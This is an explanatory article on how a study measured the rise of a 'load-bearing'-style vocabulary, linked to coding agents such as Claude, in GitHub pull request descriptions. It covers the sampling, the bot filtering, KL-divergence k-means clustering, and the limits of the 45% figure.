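# AI-linked vocabulary in GitHub pull requests: how the 45% figure was measured and what it shows

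## What the study reported

GitHub is a website where programmers store and work together on source code. In August 2026 the machine-learning researcher Louis Abraham published *The load-bearing vocabulary of Claude*, an analysis of the short texts that accompany proposed code changes there. Abraham gathered 47,464 of these texts, the earliest from January 2025, and had a program sort them into eight groups by their words alone. One group grew from 1.0% of the texts at the start of 2025 to about 45% in the four weeks ending August 17, 2026. Its most typical word was "load-bearing", which many programmers had come to associate with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models.

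Readers soon quoted the 45% as a finding about how Claude writes, and some took it to show how much Claude writes. Both readings need other evidence, because the sorting program had no information about who or what wrote the texts.

### Pull requests and the people who post them

A software project on GitHub is stored in a repository, which holds its files and a history of every change to them. To change the project, a programmer usually edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of code changes into the project. GitHub shows reviewers which lines would change, and they can comment, ask for corrections, and accept or reject the whole proposal.

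Each pull request has a title and room for a description, the text that explains the change. Here is an invented one, for a program that handles invoices:

> Fixes the date filter on the invoices page. The filter ignored the user's time zone, so an invoice issued late in the evening could show up under the next day. Adds a test for this case.

Pull request descriptions are free text. Some run to several pages, but many programmers leave the box empty or type a single line. Abraham analysed only the descriptions, not the code or the discussion underneath.

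Until a few years ago, a person almost always wrote the description, unless a simple script had filled in a template. Now coding agents also write descriptions. These are AI systems that edit code, run tools and can write and open pull requests; Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used ones. When a programmer asks an agent to fix the invoice filter, the agent finds and repairs the fault, then drafts the description, since it already has the details. The agent often works through the programmer's own GitHub login, or the programmer copies its draft into the box. In both cases, GitHub shows the programmer's account as the author, although a model wrote the text.

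By the summer of 2026, some programmers were complaining about AI-written pull request text. On July 8 the developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the engineer Kenton Varda, who had just banned AI-written change descriptions from his team. Varda complained that they repeated details anyone could see in the code and left out the wider purpose of the change, which is what a reviewer needs. In *Write for people*, published on August 13, Vicki Boykis (2026) wrote that she now found pull request titles and descriptions unreadable, and she attributed this to people generating explanations instead of writing them. Two complaints can't establish how common the practice was, but they do show that people were posting such text as part of ordinary work, and that it had a recognisable style, before Abraham measured it.

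### The question and the result

Abraham's background is in statistics and building AI products. In *About me (resume)*, he lists studies in mathematics and computer science at École polytechnique and ETH Zurich, a gold medal in the ICPC programming contest, and machine-learning research with the Stanford statistician Rob Tibshirani. He was also a doctoral candidate in financial economics; Panthéon-Sorbonne's university profile, *M. Louis Abraham*, gives his thesis subject as socially responsible investment and the trust of savers. The Org's professional profile, *Louis Abraham*, says he leads a team that puts AI agents into production at H Company. He also used agents to make the project's web page.

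The project examined whether descriptions fall into distinct writing styles and how the share of each had changed since the start of 2025. In the project's README, the introductory file of its repository, Abraham described the texts as "grouped by the words they are written with", without a list of suspicious words.

A later count by another programmer shows why the missing list matters. Hillel Wayne noticed that AI-generated specifications kept using the word "spine" and searched GitHub for public pull requests with that word in the title (*The LLMs yearn for the spines*, 2026). The search found over 17,000 from January 2026 to the start of September, about 20 times as many as in all of 2025, while the total number of pull requests had grown only about one and a half times. This method is quick and fairly convincing for one word, but it can only test a word that somebody already suspects,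 and people who look for AI vocabulary will tend to find some.

Abraham's program instead compared how often each word occurred in each description and put descriptions with similar word frequencies into the same vocabulary group (statisticians call it a cluster). There were eight groups, and every description went into exactly one. The one that matters most here, the growing group, went from 1.0% to about 45% of descriptions.

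"Load-bearing" ranked first on that group's list of distinctive words, meaning words much more frequent inside the group than outside it. Builders use the term for a wall that holds up part of a house, and in software it describes a part that other things depend on. A description in this style might call the time-zone conversion in the invoice program "load-bearing", where a plainer one would say that the filter needs it. "Genuine" and "outright" also ranked high. Other words whose use had grown more than tenfold were ordinary, among them "nothing", "worse" and "ever". A distinctive word can still be rare, and a description can belong to the group without containing "load-bearing".

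The corpus, meaning all the descriptions that Abraham analysed, is tiny compared with GitHub. Wayne's search found about 110 million public pull requests for the first eight months of 2026 alone, more than 2,000 for every description in the corpus. But even a random sample of 2,000 descriptions would be enough to estimate a share of 45% to within about two percentage points. The way the descriptions were chosen could distort the figure much more than their number.

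If the growing group's share rose from 1% to 45%, the combined share of all the others fell from 99% to 55%. Assuming the corpus is a fair picture of GitHub, the number of pull requests written in the older ways probably still held steady or grew, because the total rose so much. By Wayne's count, eight months of 2026 brought about one and a half times as many pull requests as the whole of 2025, so the monthly number more than doubled. Fifty-five per cent of a doubled total is slightly more than 99% of the original one.

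### From a running joke to a statistic

"Load-bearing" was a joke about Claude well before the study. *How to stop Claude from saying load-bearing* (joladev, 2026), published on July 14, 2026, provides a small script that changes what Claude Code displays. It replaces "load-bearing" with "cooked" and "seam", another word Claude favours, with "whatchamacallit". When Abraham's page appeared with "load-bearing" in its title and at the top of its list, its readers already had Claude as an explanation.

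Abraham presented the project on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, as a "Show HN", the site's label for members' own projects. Four Signals' *The load-bearing vocabulary of Claude* (2026), an aggregator's entry for the submission, is dated August 27. The same day, a Mastodon user, hrbrmstr (2026), shared a three-sentence summary with a link to the page, and the technology writer John Gruber (2026) quoted the README on his blog, Daring Fireball. Wayne's count of "spine" followed on September 16.

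The page has changed since these early accounts were written. Abraham set it to update daily, and during the Hacker News discussion he added a search box and enlarged the collection to 1,000 pull requests a day. The figures of 47,464 descriptions and 45% come from the August version.

### One number, several claims

Stated cautiously, the result is that a vocabulary linked to AI spread through pull request descriptions. The summary that hrbrmstr quoted claims about this much when it says the group's words "should look familiar to anyone who uses coding agents". The link rests on people who read a lot of agent output recognizing the words. That is decent evidence that agents had something to do with the rise, particularly since the program picked the words without being told what to find, but it doesn't identify which agent. The University of Waterloo's *What is “Claudish”?*, an interview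 with the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, explains the nickname "Claudish" as the style of Claude Code "and other coding agents". The terms come from existing technical fields, and some human engineers surely wrote "load-bearing" in 2019, but Claude stands out for how often it uses such terms and how tightly it packs them together.

Abraham's title goes further and attributes the vocabulary to Claude, and Gruber introduced the project as showing "how repetitive Claude is in the words it chooses". Anthropic had said that Claude would start using SynthID-Text, Google's method for hiding a statistical watermark in generated text. Google concedes that the method makes different answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike, and Gruber worried that Claude already had too little variety before any watermark. He may be right, but the 45% figure can't show it, because measuring how repetitive Claude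 is would require comparing texts known to be Claude's with each other. Abraham's texts were by unknown authors, and he told Hacker News readers himself that he was not tracking Claude's habits.

The third version is the one hrbrmstr passed on, in which the group "represented 45% of all human-attributed pull requests last month". "Human-attributed" means that GitHub lists a person, not a recognised bot, as the author. It remains unclear whether that person wrote the words. At least one reader on Hacker News took the result to mean that Claude had written about 40% of supposedly human pull requests, which treats the label as a count of people passing off a machine's work as their own. The summary should also refer to all such pull requests in the sample, not all of them. It dates the group's appearance to 2026, but according to the README, descriptions that fitted the group already made up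 1.0% of the corpus at the start of 2025.

An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. In a set of 100 descriptions posted from personal accounts, 45 fall into the growing group. Claude wrote 30 of those, other agents wrote 10, and people wrote 5. Of the remaining 55, other agents wrote 15 in a style the program put elsewhere, and people wrote the other 40. The growing group's share is then 45%, Claude's share is 30%, and the share written by AI is 55%. A chart of vocabulary groups would show only the first figure.

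Abraham first drew pull requests from GitHub's public record and removed those from automated accounts. A program then counted the words in each remaining description and sorted the descriptions into eight groups, using a measure of how badly one set of word frequencies predicts another. The 45% figure comes from the share of each group over time. Because the sorting depends on choices such as the number of groups and a random starting point, the next step is to check whether other reasonable choices give a similar figure. Estimating how many descriptions AI wrote would also require some descriptions whose authors are known, to see how often the group includes AI text and how often it includes a person's. Attributing text to Claude in particular would require examples from rival models too. Judging a single pull request is harder still, because a pattern across thousands of texts may be weak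 evidence about any one of them.

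## Collecting descriptions and removing automated accounts

For each day from the start of 2025, Abraham's program picked a random five-minute window, used GitHub's search interface to find pull requests opened in that window, and kept the first 100. The date determines the window, so anyone who runs the program again gets the same windows. Abraham used only complete weeks, which have 700 pull requests each.

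These numbers fit the search interface, which returns 100 records a page and at most 1,000 per query. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in AI compilers, split its longer searches by year to stay under the query limit. A program can send ten requests a minute without logging in, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). If Abraham's program needed one page per day of history, it could have fetched everything in about an hour. He later switched to 1,000 a day, the most that one query can return.

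In practice, each day's sample covers much less than five minutes. Wayne counted 110 million public pull requests in the first eight months of 2026, which is roughly 450,000 a day, or nearly 1,600 in an average five-minute window. At that rate, the first 100 arrive in about twenty seconds. In 2025, when there were fewer pull requests, they would have taken about twice as long.

Each day's sample covers only a few seconds, so a script that opens dozens of pull requests at once can take up much of it. The 45% figure comes from only 28 of these samples, one for each day of the last four weeks. Descriptions posted within the same few seconds may be more alike than descriptions drawn independently, so a margin of two percentage points is probably too narrow.

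Taking a fixed number of pull requests per day also means that a quiet Sunday night supplies as many as a busy Tuesday afternoon, so those posted at quiet times are more likely to be selected. If programmers leave agents running over the weekend, the sample will slightly overstate the agents' share. That bias was probably similar in 2025 and 2026, so it probably affects the 45% figure more than the rise.

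### Removing bots

Automated accounts were opening pull requests long before coding agents existed. Many update libraries, the ready-made code a project uses, and paste the library's release notes into the description. Wayne found such text when he searched for "ladder", which appeared in over 30,000 pull requests in 2022. Almost all of those he sampled were automatic upgrades of boto3, a library for Amazon's cloud services, and the upgrade text mentioned "ABR package ladders". He counted only titles after that.

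Abraham excluded four automated apps from the search so they wouldn't take up places among the 100. After collecting the descriptions, he removed Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, and every account whose name ended in "-bot" or "[bot]", the usual ending for GitHub apps. The name filter removed 7,901 rows from 1,042 accounts, about 13% of the collected rows.

This rule is easy to repeat, but it misses some bots. GitHub also labels each account as a user or a bot, and those labels can also be wrong. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) notes that GitHub lists pytorchmergebot, a bot that merges code for the PyTorch project, as a user. Abraham's filter would also miss this bot because its name has no hyphen before "bot".

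Wider filters can mistake people for bots. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) combined GitHub's label with a list of 385 known bots and a search for "bot" anywhere in the name, which would also match a person called Abbott. *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development* (2026) also considered behaviour, such as whether an account kept repeating the same message. Its automatic scoring flagged 337 of 36,885 accounts. Two researchers then checked them by hand, and the final dataset contained only 105 confirmed bots.

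Abraham's narrower rule probably keeps more human authors but also more bots. Older types of bots mostly post fixed templates, which are unlikely to resemble the growing group's prose, so any that remain probably lower the 45% figure.

The filter removes some descriptions written by coding agents and keeps others, depending on which account the agent uses. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that an agent may open a pull request under its own account or as the user who started it. The filter removes descriptions posted from the agent Devin's own account, devin-ai-integration[bot], but keeps those that an agent posts through a programmer's personal login.

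*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found the same division in commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request. The agent OpenHands made commits under a single registered identity, while traces of another agent, Aider, appeared in the names of 355 developers. Abraham's filter therefore removes much of the most openly AI-written text. The remaining text is closer to the "human-attributed" pull requests in hrbrmstr's summary, though it still includes text from unrecognised bots.

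### Limiting each author to three a week

One account posted the same sentence 147 times in two weeks. If all 147 copies were among the 1,400 rows collected in that period, they made up more than a tenth of that sample. A sorting program could easily have classified the repeated sentence as a writing style. Abraham therefore kept at most three descriptions per author per week.

The cap rarely affects ordinary programmers. In 2026 the sample included about one public pull request in 4,500, so someone who opened 20 in a week had less than a 1% chance of appearing in that week's sample. To appear four times, an account would normally have to open many thousands of pull requests a week, or a large batch within the few seconds that the program sampled. In effect the cap is a second bot filter, based on behaviour instead of names. It limits such accounts to three descriptions a week but doesn't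 remove them, and it doesn't stop one operator from spreading the same text across many accounts.

### From 58,800 rows to 47,464 descriptions

The published figures are enough to reconstruct most of the steps from the collected rows to the final corpus. January 1, 2025 to August 17, 2026, inclusive, is 594 days, or 84 complete weeks with six days left over. At 700 rows a week, 84 weeks gives 58,800 rows.

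| Step | Rows removed | Rows left | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 84 complete weeks of 700 | – | 58,800 | Inferred from the dates and the sampling rule |
| Filter on account names | 7,901 | 50,899 | Abraham's figure for the removal; the rest by subtraction |
| Author cap and any other exclusions | 3,435 | 47,464 | Abraham's final total; the removal by subtraction |

The reported 13% supports the starting figure, since 7,901 is 13.4% of 58,800. It is less clear how the last 3,435 rows divide. The cap must account for some, and others may have had too few usable words left after the program applied its word-frequency thresholds.

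The number 3,435 looks small to cover both blank descriptions and the cap, so Abraham may have excluded blank descriptions before counting to 100. If so, the 45% is a share of pull requests that have a description, and the share of all pull requests would be lower.

The final corpus has 5,024,747 words. The median description has 65 words, but the mean is about 106 because some are very long. Each description counts once in the 45%, whatever its length. The corpus averages 565 descriptions a week, so the last four weeks should contain about 2,260, roughly 1,000 of them in the growing group.

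### Why the first version failed

Abraham had first tried GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. GitHub publishes a feed of events, such as new pull requests and comments, and GH Archive saves each one as it happens, so its record can outlast later changes. That made it an obvious source for a study reaching back to January 2025. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) uses GH Archive for the same reason, to check whether code missing from another collection had once been on GitHub.

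"Load-bearing" appeared in only 17 documents, which was implausible because programmers were already joking about how often they saw it. The archive had begun losing events in 2025, and Abraham estimated the resulting error at a factor of 158.

A change at GitHub probably explains much of this. GitHub (2025) announced in August that it would shorten the entries in its event feed, and pull request entries were among those that would lose the most. The main change was due on October 7. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports that the archive has no pull request descriptions after October 9. The archive would therefore have held plenty of text from before the vocabulary spread but almost none from the months when it was spreading fastest.

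The archive was also missing whole events. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue (a bug report or request posted to a project) and pull request created from June to September 2026. For August, the archive held only about 2% of the issues they had found. A sample that small can still be useful if the losses are close to random, and the hidden instructions to AI agents that Nakibly and Babo were studying were about as common in the archive's issues as in their own collection. But a larger sample of archived pull requests would not have helped Abraham if the descriptions were gone.

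GitHub said that no data would be lost, because programs could use the identifying number in each event to request the full record. That works for pull request descriptions, with extra requests, as long as the pull request is still public. But *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) ends its data in September 2025 because the names of commit authors left the feed on October 8 and no public source can restore them. Missing events are also hard to recover later because GitHub cut the time events stay in the feed from 90 days to 30, starting on January 30, 2025 (*Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API*, 2024).

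Abraham found the mistake because the count for "load-bearing" didn't match what he had expected before he sorted anything. He used the word only to check the source, not to guide the sorting. Without such a well-known word, he might have missed the mistake.

### Search, a full collection or selected projects

Abraham got the missing descriptions through search, which can find pull requests by date across all of GitHub. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) also used search, because GitHub's ordinary lists of a project's pull requests have no date filter.

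Search results can also be incomplete. On April 28, 2026, a repair job meant for one repository deleted nearly 1.8 billion pull request records from the search index, about 49% of the total. According to GitHub's *Incomplete pull request results in repositories* (2026), the pull requests themselves were safe and the index was complete again by May 1. The job had deleted a continuous range of record numbers, so it may have emptied some periods while leaving others intact. A sample drawn that week could have been badly skewed. Abraham's should be unaffected if he collected it shortly before publishing in August.

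Search returns a description as it stands at the time of the search, including later edits, and it can't return anything from a repository that its owner has since deleted or made private. Pull requests from January 2025 had more than a year and a half to disappear, while those from August 2026 had a few days. Short-lived experiments and spam are therefore probably more common in the recent part of the corpus. If people tend to use agents for such projects, this would exaggerate the rise somewhat, though it is unlikely to explain most of a change from 1% to 45%.

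Nakibly and Babo went through GitHub hour by hour and collected 95,075,061 issues and pull requests. A full collection like theirs would avoid the odd twenty-second samples, but it is far larger than needed to estimate a share near one half. A few thousand descriptions spread over more moments of the day would remove most of the sampling error with a tiny fraction of the work.

Many researchers choose projects before collecting pull requests. *An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions* (2026) uses 6,505,113 closed pull requests from 5,012 repositories, each with at least 10 contributors, 500 commits, 50 closed pull requests and a year of history. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) studied about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects to see how the contents of a description relate to the outcome of review. *Testing with Coding Agents* kept only merged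 pull requests because it studied the tests that projects accept.

Such collections are better for learning what reviewers in established projects have to read. They would be a poor source for the newest four weeks because they omit pull requests still waiting for review. Keeping only merged pull requests would also remove the text of those that reviewers rejected. Other research datasets identify pull requests that agents wrote, which is more useful for studying authorship than for measuring a general trend.

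### What a share of pull requests measures

Abraham's sample represents newly opened public pull requests of any quality, whether or not anyone merged them. A careful fix to a widely used database counts the same as a student's experiment. The sample excludes private repositories, where many companies keep their code.

As the vocabulary spread, GitHub was also growing quickly. Nakibly and Babo counted 18.9 million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 and 29.4 million in September, an increase of 55%. GitHub (2026) wrote in April that the number of repositories was "growing faster than ever". The sample stayed at 100 descriptions a day, so each one represented more and more pull requests. This doesn't make an estimate of a share less accurate, but the people and programs opening pull requests were probably changing too.

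Agents account for at least part of the growth. Wayne cites inside figures, obtained by the technology writer Gergely Orosz, that show 71.7 million more AI-written pull requests this year than last. Wayne believes this number includes private repositories, so he can't subtract it from his own count of public ones. Still, the increase makes it unlikely that the same people were simply opening the same pull requests and describing them in new words.

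Suppose, for example, that 100 programmers each open two pull requests a month, all written by hand. Ten of them then start using an agent that writes their descriptions, and each of the ten now opens 20 a month. The other 90 change nothing. Agents now write 200 of the 380 descriptions, or 53%, although only one programmer in ten uses an agent. The author cap would not correct this, because 20 a month is far too few to trigger it.

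The share could also rise without anyone opening more pull requests. If a team's agent moves from its own bot account to its members' logins, descriptions that the name filter used to remove will enter the corpus. Someone who opens a first pull request with an agent's help also adds to the growing group, even if no established programmer has changed style.

Reviewers have to read whatever arrives, so the share of pull requests is the useful number for them, regardless of why it rose. Abraham would have needed to follow the same accounts from 2025 into 2026 to find out how many programmers had changed the way they write. He sampled one pull request in several thousand, so the same person would rarely appear twice.

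## Sorting descriptions by their words

To compare Abraham's 47,464 descriptions, a program first turned them into numbers. It counted how often each word appeared in a description and divided that count by the description's total number of words, so "test" has a frequency of 0.04 in a 50-word text that uses it twice. This step discards word order, so "the test fixes the bug" and "the bug fixes the test" have the same word frequencies.

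Counting single words also misses phrasing that many readers associate with AI, such as "it's not X, it's Y". Abraham tried to detect constructions like this in a prototype but wasn't sure how to do it systematically.

### Choosing the vocabulary

Five million words of pull request text contain many file names, usernames and misspellings that occur only once or twice. Abraham used a word only if it appeared at least 45 times, in at least 25 descriptions, from at least 20 accounts.

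Forty-five uses in a corpus of this size is about nine per million words, so fairly rare words can still qualify. A word must also appear in at least 25 descriptions, which excludes words repeated in only a few very long texts, and be used by at least 20 accounts, which excludes one team's jargon.

"Load-bearing" appears in 93 descriptions from 92 accounts, so only one account used it in two descriptions. "Pullrequest" appears in 201 descriptions, more than twice as many, but it was excluded because they come from 17 accounts, an average of about 12 each. The limit of three descriptions per author per week doesn't prevent this, because an account can post the same template for months without exceeding it. If "pullrequest" had stayed in, the program might have built a group around a few accounts' template.

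Anyone repeating the work also has to keep hyphenated words whole. A program that splits "load-bearing" would count "load" and "bearing" separately, and "load" is an ordinary word in software.

The thresholds make the method slow to pick up new words. If agents had adopted a word in the final week of the sample, it would have needed to appear in about one of every 23 descriptions that week to reach 25.

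### Measuring how well a description fits a group

Each vocabulary group has a profile, which lists a typical frequency for every word in the vocabulary. To compare a description with a profile, Abraham used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how badly one set of word frequencies predicts another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the frequency of word w in the description, q(w) is its frequency in the profile, and Σ means adding up over all words. The total is zero if the two sets of frequencies are identical, and positive otherwise. The figures below use natural logarithms.

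Suppose the vocabulary has only three words: "fix", "bump" (programmers "bump" a library when they move to a newer version) and "load-bearing". A description uses "fix" twice and each of the others once, so its frequencies are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The program compares the description with two profiles, A and B.

| Word | Description | Profile A | Added to divergence from A | Profile B | Added to divergence from B |
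|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| fix | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| bump | 0.25 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| load-bearing | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.60 | | 0.01 |

The description is at a distance of 0.60 from profile A and 0.01 from profile B, so it goes in group B. "Load-bearing" accounts for most of the difference, because it makes up 25% of the description but only 1% of profile A.

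This sensitivity to rare words is a good reason to use KL divergence here. The more common choice, squared distance, squares the difference between two frequencies. Suppose a 65-word description contains "load-bearing" once. The word occurs 93 times per million words in the growing group and 0.76 times per million in the rest of the corpus. Both frequencies are so close to zero that comparing the description with one profile rather than the other changes the word's contribution to the squared distance by only about 3 millionths. A slight difference between the profiles in their use of "the", say 5% against 6%, could easily change the distance by 100 millionths. KL divergence uses the ratio between frequencies, so "load-bearing" would have about eight times as much effect as "the".

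The order of p and q matters too. Swapping the description and profile A gives 0.25 instead of 0.60. Putting the description first suits short texts, because a 65-word description can't contain the whole vocabulary and the words it leaves out add nothing to the total. If the profile came first, any word missing from the description would make the divergence infinite.

Even with the description first, the result is infinite if the description contains a word whose frequency in the profile is exactly zero. In the final groups, "load-bearing" occurs only three times outside the growing group, so at least four of the other seven groups don't contain it at all. One use of the word would rule out those groups, even if the rest of the description fitted one of them perfectly.

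The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a tiny amount to every frequency in a profile so that an unseen word becomes very unlikely instead of impossible. The amount affects how much a single rare word can shift a description towards one group, so anyone repeating the study should check this setting in Abraham's code.

### The assign-and-update loop

The program needs profiles to sort the descriptions, but it also needs sorted descriptions to calculate the profiles. It starts with eight rough profiles, which depend on a random seed, and then alternates between two steps:

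1. It assigns each description to the profile with the lowest KL divergence.
2. It replaces each profile with the average word frequencies of the descriptions now in that group.

The procedure, called k-means, stops when no description changes group. The k is the number of groups. The summary that hrbrmstr shared calls Abraham's version "KL-divergence k-means". Statisticians also call it Bregman hard clustering. *Bregman Power k-Means for Clustering Exponential Family Data* (2022) uses that name for k-means with any of a family of divergences. "Hard" means that each description belongs entirely to one group.

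Another round of the example shows how the loop can move a description from one group to another. Group B has gained two descriptions, and the second step averages its three members to get a new profile B, with frequencies of about 0.43 for "fix", 0.18 for "bump" and 0.38 for "load-bearing". Profile A stays the same because group A's members still average to the old values.

| Description (fix, bump, load-bearing) | Divergence from A | From old B | From new B |
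|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2: 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 3.19 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 3: 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Description 2 uses "load-bearing" many times, which has moved the profile closer to it. Description 3 is now closer to A, so it switches groups in the next round, and the program recalculates both averages.

The average is the best profile for a given set of members because it minimizes their total divergence from the profile. If N descriptions have average m, their total divergence from any profile q equals their total divergence from m plus N times KL(m‖q). Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals m and positive otherwise. In the example, replacing group B's old profile with the average lowers the total for its three members from 0.69 to 0.64.

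Squared distance has the same property, and so do all the other Bregman divergences. *Strong Coresets for Hard and Soft Bregman Clustering* (2015) gives their general formula, which starts from a strictly convex function φ, meaning one that always curves upwards:

d(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − ∇φ(q) · (p − q)

This is the gap at p between φ and the flat surface that touches it at q. If φ is the sum of the squared frequencies, the formula gives squared distance. If φ is Σ p(w) · log p(w), which is Shannon's entropy with the sign reversed, it gives KL divergence, as long as the frequencies add up to one. In 2005 Banerjee and colleagues proved that Bregman divergences are the only ones for which the average is always the best centre. *Clustering above Exponential Families with Tempered Exponential Measures* (2022) explains that this property lets the same loop work for the whole family. Abraham could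 therefore use KL divergence in ordinary k-means without changing the procedure.

Neither step can increase the total divergence, and there are only finitely many ways to sort the descriptions, so the loop eventually stops. It may stop at a grouping that neither step can improve even though a better one exists, so the starting point can affect the final groups.

### Why KL divergence suits word counts

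KL divergence can also be understood in terms of probability. Suppose each group is a bag of words in the proportions of its profile, and someone writes a description by drawing words from one bag, putting each back before drawing the next. The four-word description in the example has a probability of 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.39 × 0.01, or about 0.0014, if the words come from bag A, and 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.015, if they come from bag B. These probabilities are for one order of the words, but the order doesn't affect the comparison. The description is about 10.7 times as likely under B.

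The divergences lead to the same result. They differ by 0.592, and multiplying that by the number of words, four, gives 2.37, the natural logarithm of 10.7. In general, the description is most likely under the profile with the lowest KL divergence.

Statisticians call the bag model a multinomial distribution, which belongs to a large class called exponential families. *A clusterwise supervised learning procedure based on aggregation of distances* (2019) sets out the theorem that each of these has its own matching Bregman divergence. According to *Robust Bregman Clustering* (2018), sorting with the matching divergence is the same as finding the groups that make the data most likely. For word counts, the matching divergence is KL divergence, so Abraham's choice is statistically justified and not just convenient.

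The match is exact only if longer descriptions count for more when the program updates a profile. They do if the program pools all the words in a group before calculating the frequencies. A plain average gives a one-line description as much weight as one several pages long. "KL-divergence k-means" could refer to either version, so this is another setting to check in the code.

People also don't choose words independently. Someone who mentions an invoice once will probably mention it again, and the second mention adds little evidence about style. If the example description had 40 words in the same proportions, it would be about 19 billion times as likely under B as under A in the bag model. That number shouldn't be taken literally. Abraham's program doesn't rely on its size, since it records only which group is nearest, not by how much.

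The program also ignores how common each group is. Suppose A and B were the only groups and B contained 1% of all descriptions. The four-word description, whose words are 10.7 times as likely in B as in A, would have only about a 10% chance of coming from B. If B contained 45%, the chance would be about 90%. The program assigns the description to B in both cases. Some of the 1.0% of descriptions placed in the growing group at the start of 2025 may therefore resemble that group only by chance, especially the very short ones.

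### Adding the dates afterwards

The program sorted the descriptions from all 84 weeks together, without using their dates. Abraham then counted how many descriptions from each week were in each group.

He had also tried a more elaborate model that used the release dates of AI models to constrain the groups, but he didn't find the result compelling and simplified the method. The simpler version is also easier to trust because it doesn't use dates to form the groups. If it did, the model's assumptions could have produced part of any rise after a release. Two descriptions with the same word frequencies always go to the same group, whether they date from January 2025 or August 2026.

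The period that the corpus covers still affects the grouping. The growing group's profile is an average of its members, most of which are probably recent, so the program compares descriptions from early 2025 with a profile based largely on text from 2026. If Abraham had stopped collecting in mid-2025, the program would have had few descriptions of this kind and might never have formed this group. Once the group exists, it takes in any description that fits it better than the other seven groups, including older ones from 2025.

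Abraham's page updates its analysis every day, so new descriptions can also change the profiles and move old descriptions between groups. A later version may give a different share for January 2025 even if that month's descriptions are the same.

### The group's distinctive words

"Load-bearing" tops Abraham's ranking of distinctive words by relative frequency, with 98 uses inside the growing group and three outside.

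The raw counts give a ratio of about 33 to 1, but the growing group has about 1.05 million words and the other seven groups together have about 3.97 million. "Load-bearing" therefore occurs 93 times per million words inside the group and 0.76 times per million outside, a ratio of about 123 to 1.

That ratio is imprecise because it is based on only three outside uses. Two more would have reduced it to about 74. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to ratios between roughly 40 and 600. "Load-bearing" clearly belongs near the top of the list, but its exact position depends partly on chance.

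The ratio is also somewhat inflated because the program used "load-bearing" to form the group, so a description containing the word was more likely to be placed in it. Under the bag model, one use of "load-bearing" counts about as much as two uses of words that are ten times as common inside the group as outside. In a 65-word description, that strongly favors the group, but the other words can outweigh it, as they presumably did in the few descriptions with "load-bearing" that were placed elsewhere. The ratio would probably be lower on new descriptions that were not used to form the groups.

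"Plainly", "quietly", "refusal" and "survived" came next in the version of the page that early readers saw. These words have little to do with what a program does, so they could appear in a description of almost any change. "Eleven" was also on the list. One reader's explanation was that programmers normally write the number as 11, while English style guides recommend spelling out small numbers.

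A word can annoy readers of AI text without being especially distinctive. On the updated page, "sidecar" was only 3.6 times as likely to appear in the growing group. It is an established term for a helper program that runs alongside another, so many other descriptions use it too.

### What it means to belong to the group

The 45% is the share of descriptions that the program assigned to the growing group, not the share that contain "load-bearing" or any other particular word. "Load-bearing" appears in only 93 of the 47,464 descriptions, about one in 510. Even if all 93 came from the last four weeks, more than nine in ten of the growing group's descriptions from those weeks would not contain it.

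The method also has no category for descriptions that resemble none of the profiles, so it assigns them to the nearest one.

The phrase "eight ways of writing", from the README passage that Gruber quoted, describes the groups a little loosely. Abraham described one of the others as French and Spanish, another as about design, and another as about the frontend, the part of a program that users see. Word frequencies reflect language and subject as well as style, and k-means can't separate them. If thousands of programmers started working on websites, the frontend group could grow without anyone changing how they write.

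A reader of the page commented that, apart from the French and Spanish group, the growing group seemed to be the only one made up of natural language, while the others were full of technical abbreviations and command-line options. If so, the growing group might just collect descriptions written in full English sentences. That could explain some of its members, but probably not most of the rise, because many people were already writing descriptions in ordinary English at the start of 2025, when only 1.0% of descriptions fell into the group. Words like "plainly" and "quietly" also suggest a narrower style than English prose in general.

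Plain word counts avoid these questions about what a group represents, and they don't depend on how many groups somebody chose. Wayne found "gate" somewhere in about one of every 26 public pull requests from January to the start of September 2026. In titles alone, "seam" was about 20 times as common as in all of 2025, and "lane" about 30 times. He also looked up "lamp", mostly as a joke, and found nothing unusual, so it serves as an unplanned control.

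A word count doesn't separate a word's different meanings. Wayne wondered whether some uses of "lane" referred to CPU lanes, a hardware term. K-means can separate the meanings a little better, because a description of hardware will contain other hardware words that move it towards a different group. Adding up the shares for several words can count a description twice, since it may contain both "gate" and "seam". Estimating how much text AI wrote from an excess of certain words requires further assumptions.

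Topic models would change the result in another way. They also look for sets of words that tend to occur together, but they allow each description to be a mixture. One might draw 70% of its words from one set and 30% from another. That is often more realistic for pull requests, where a programmer may write the opening line and leave the rest to an agent. (Soft clustering, the counterpart of the hard kind, is different again. It gives a probability that the whole description belongs to each group.)

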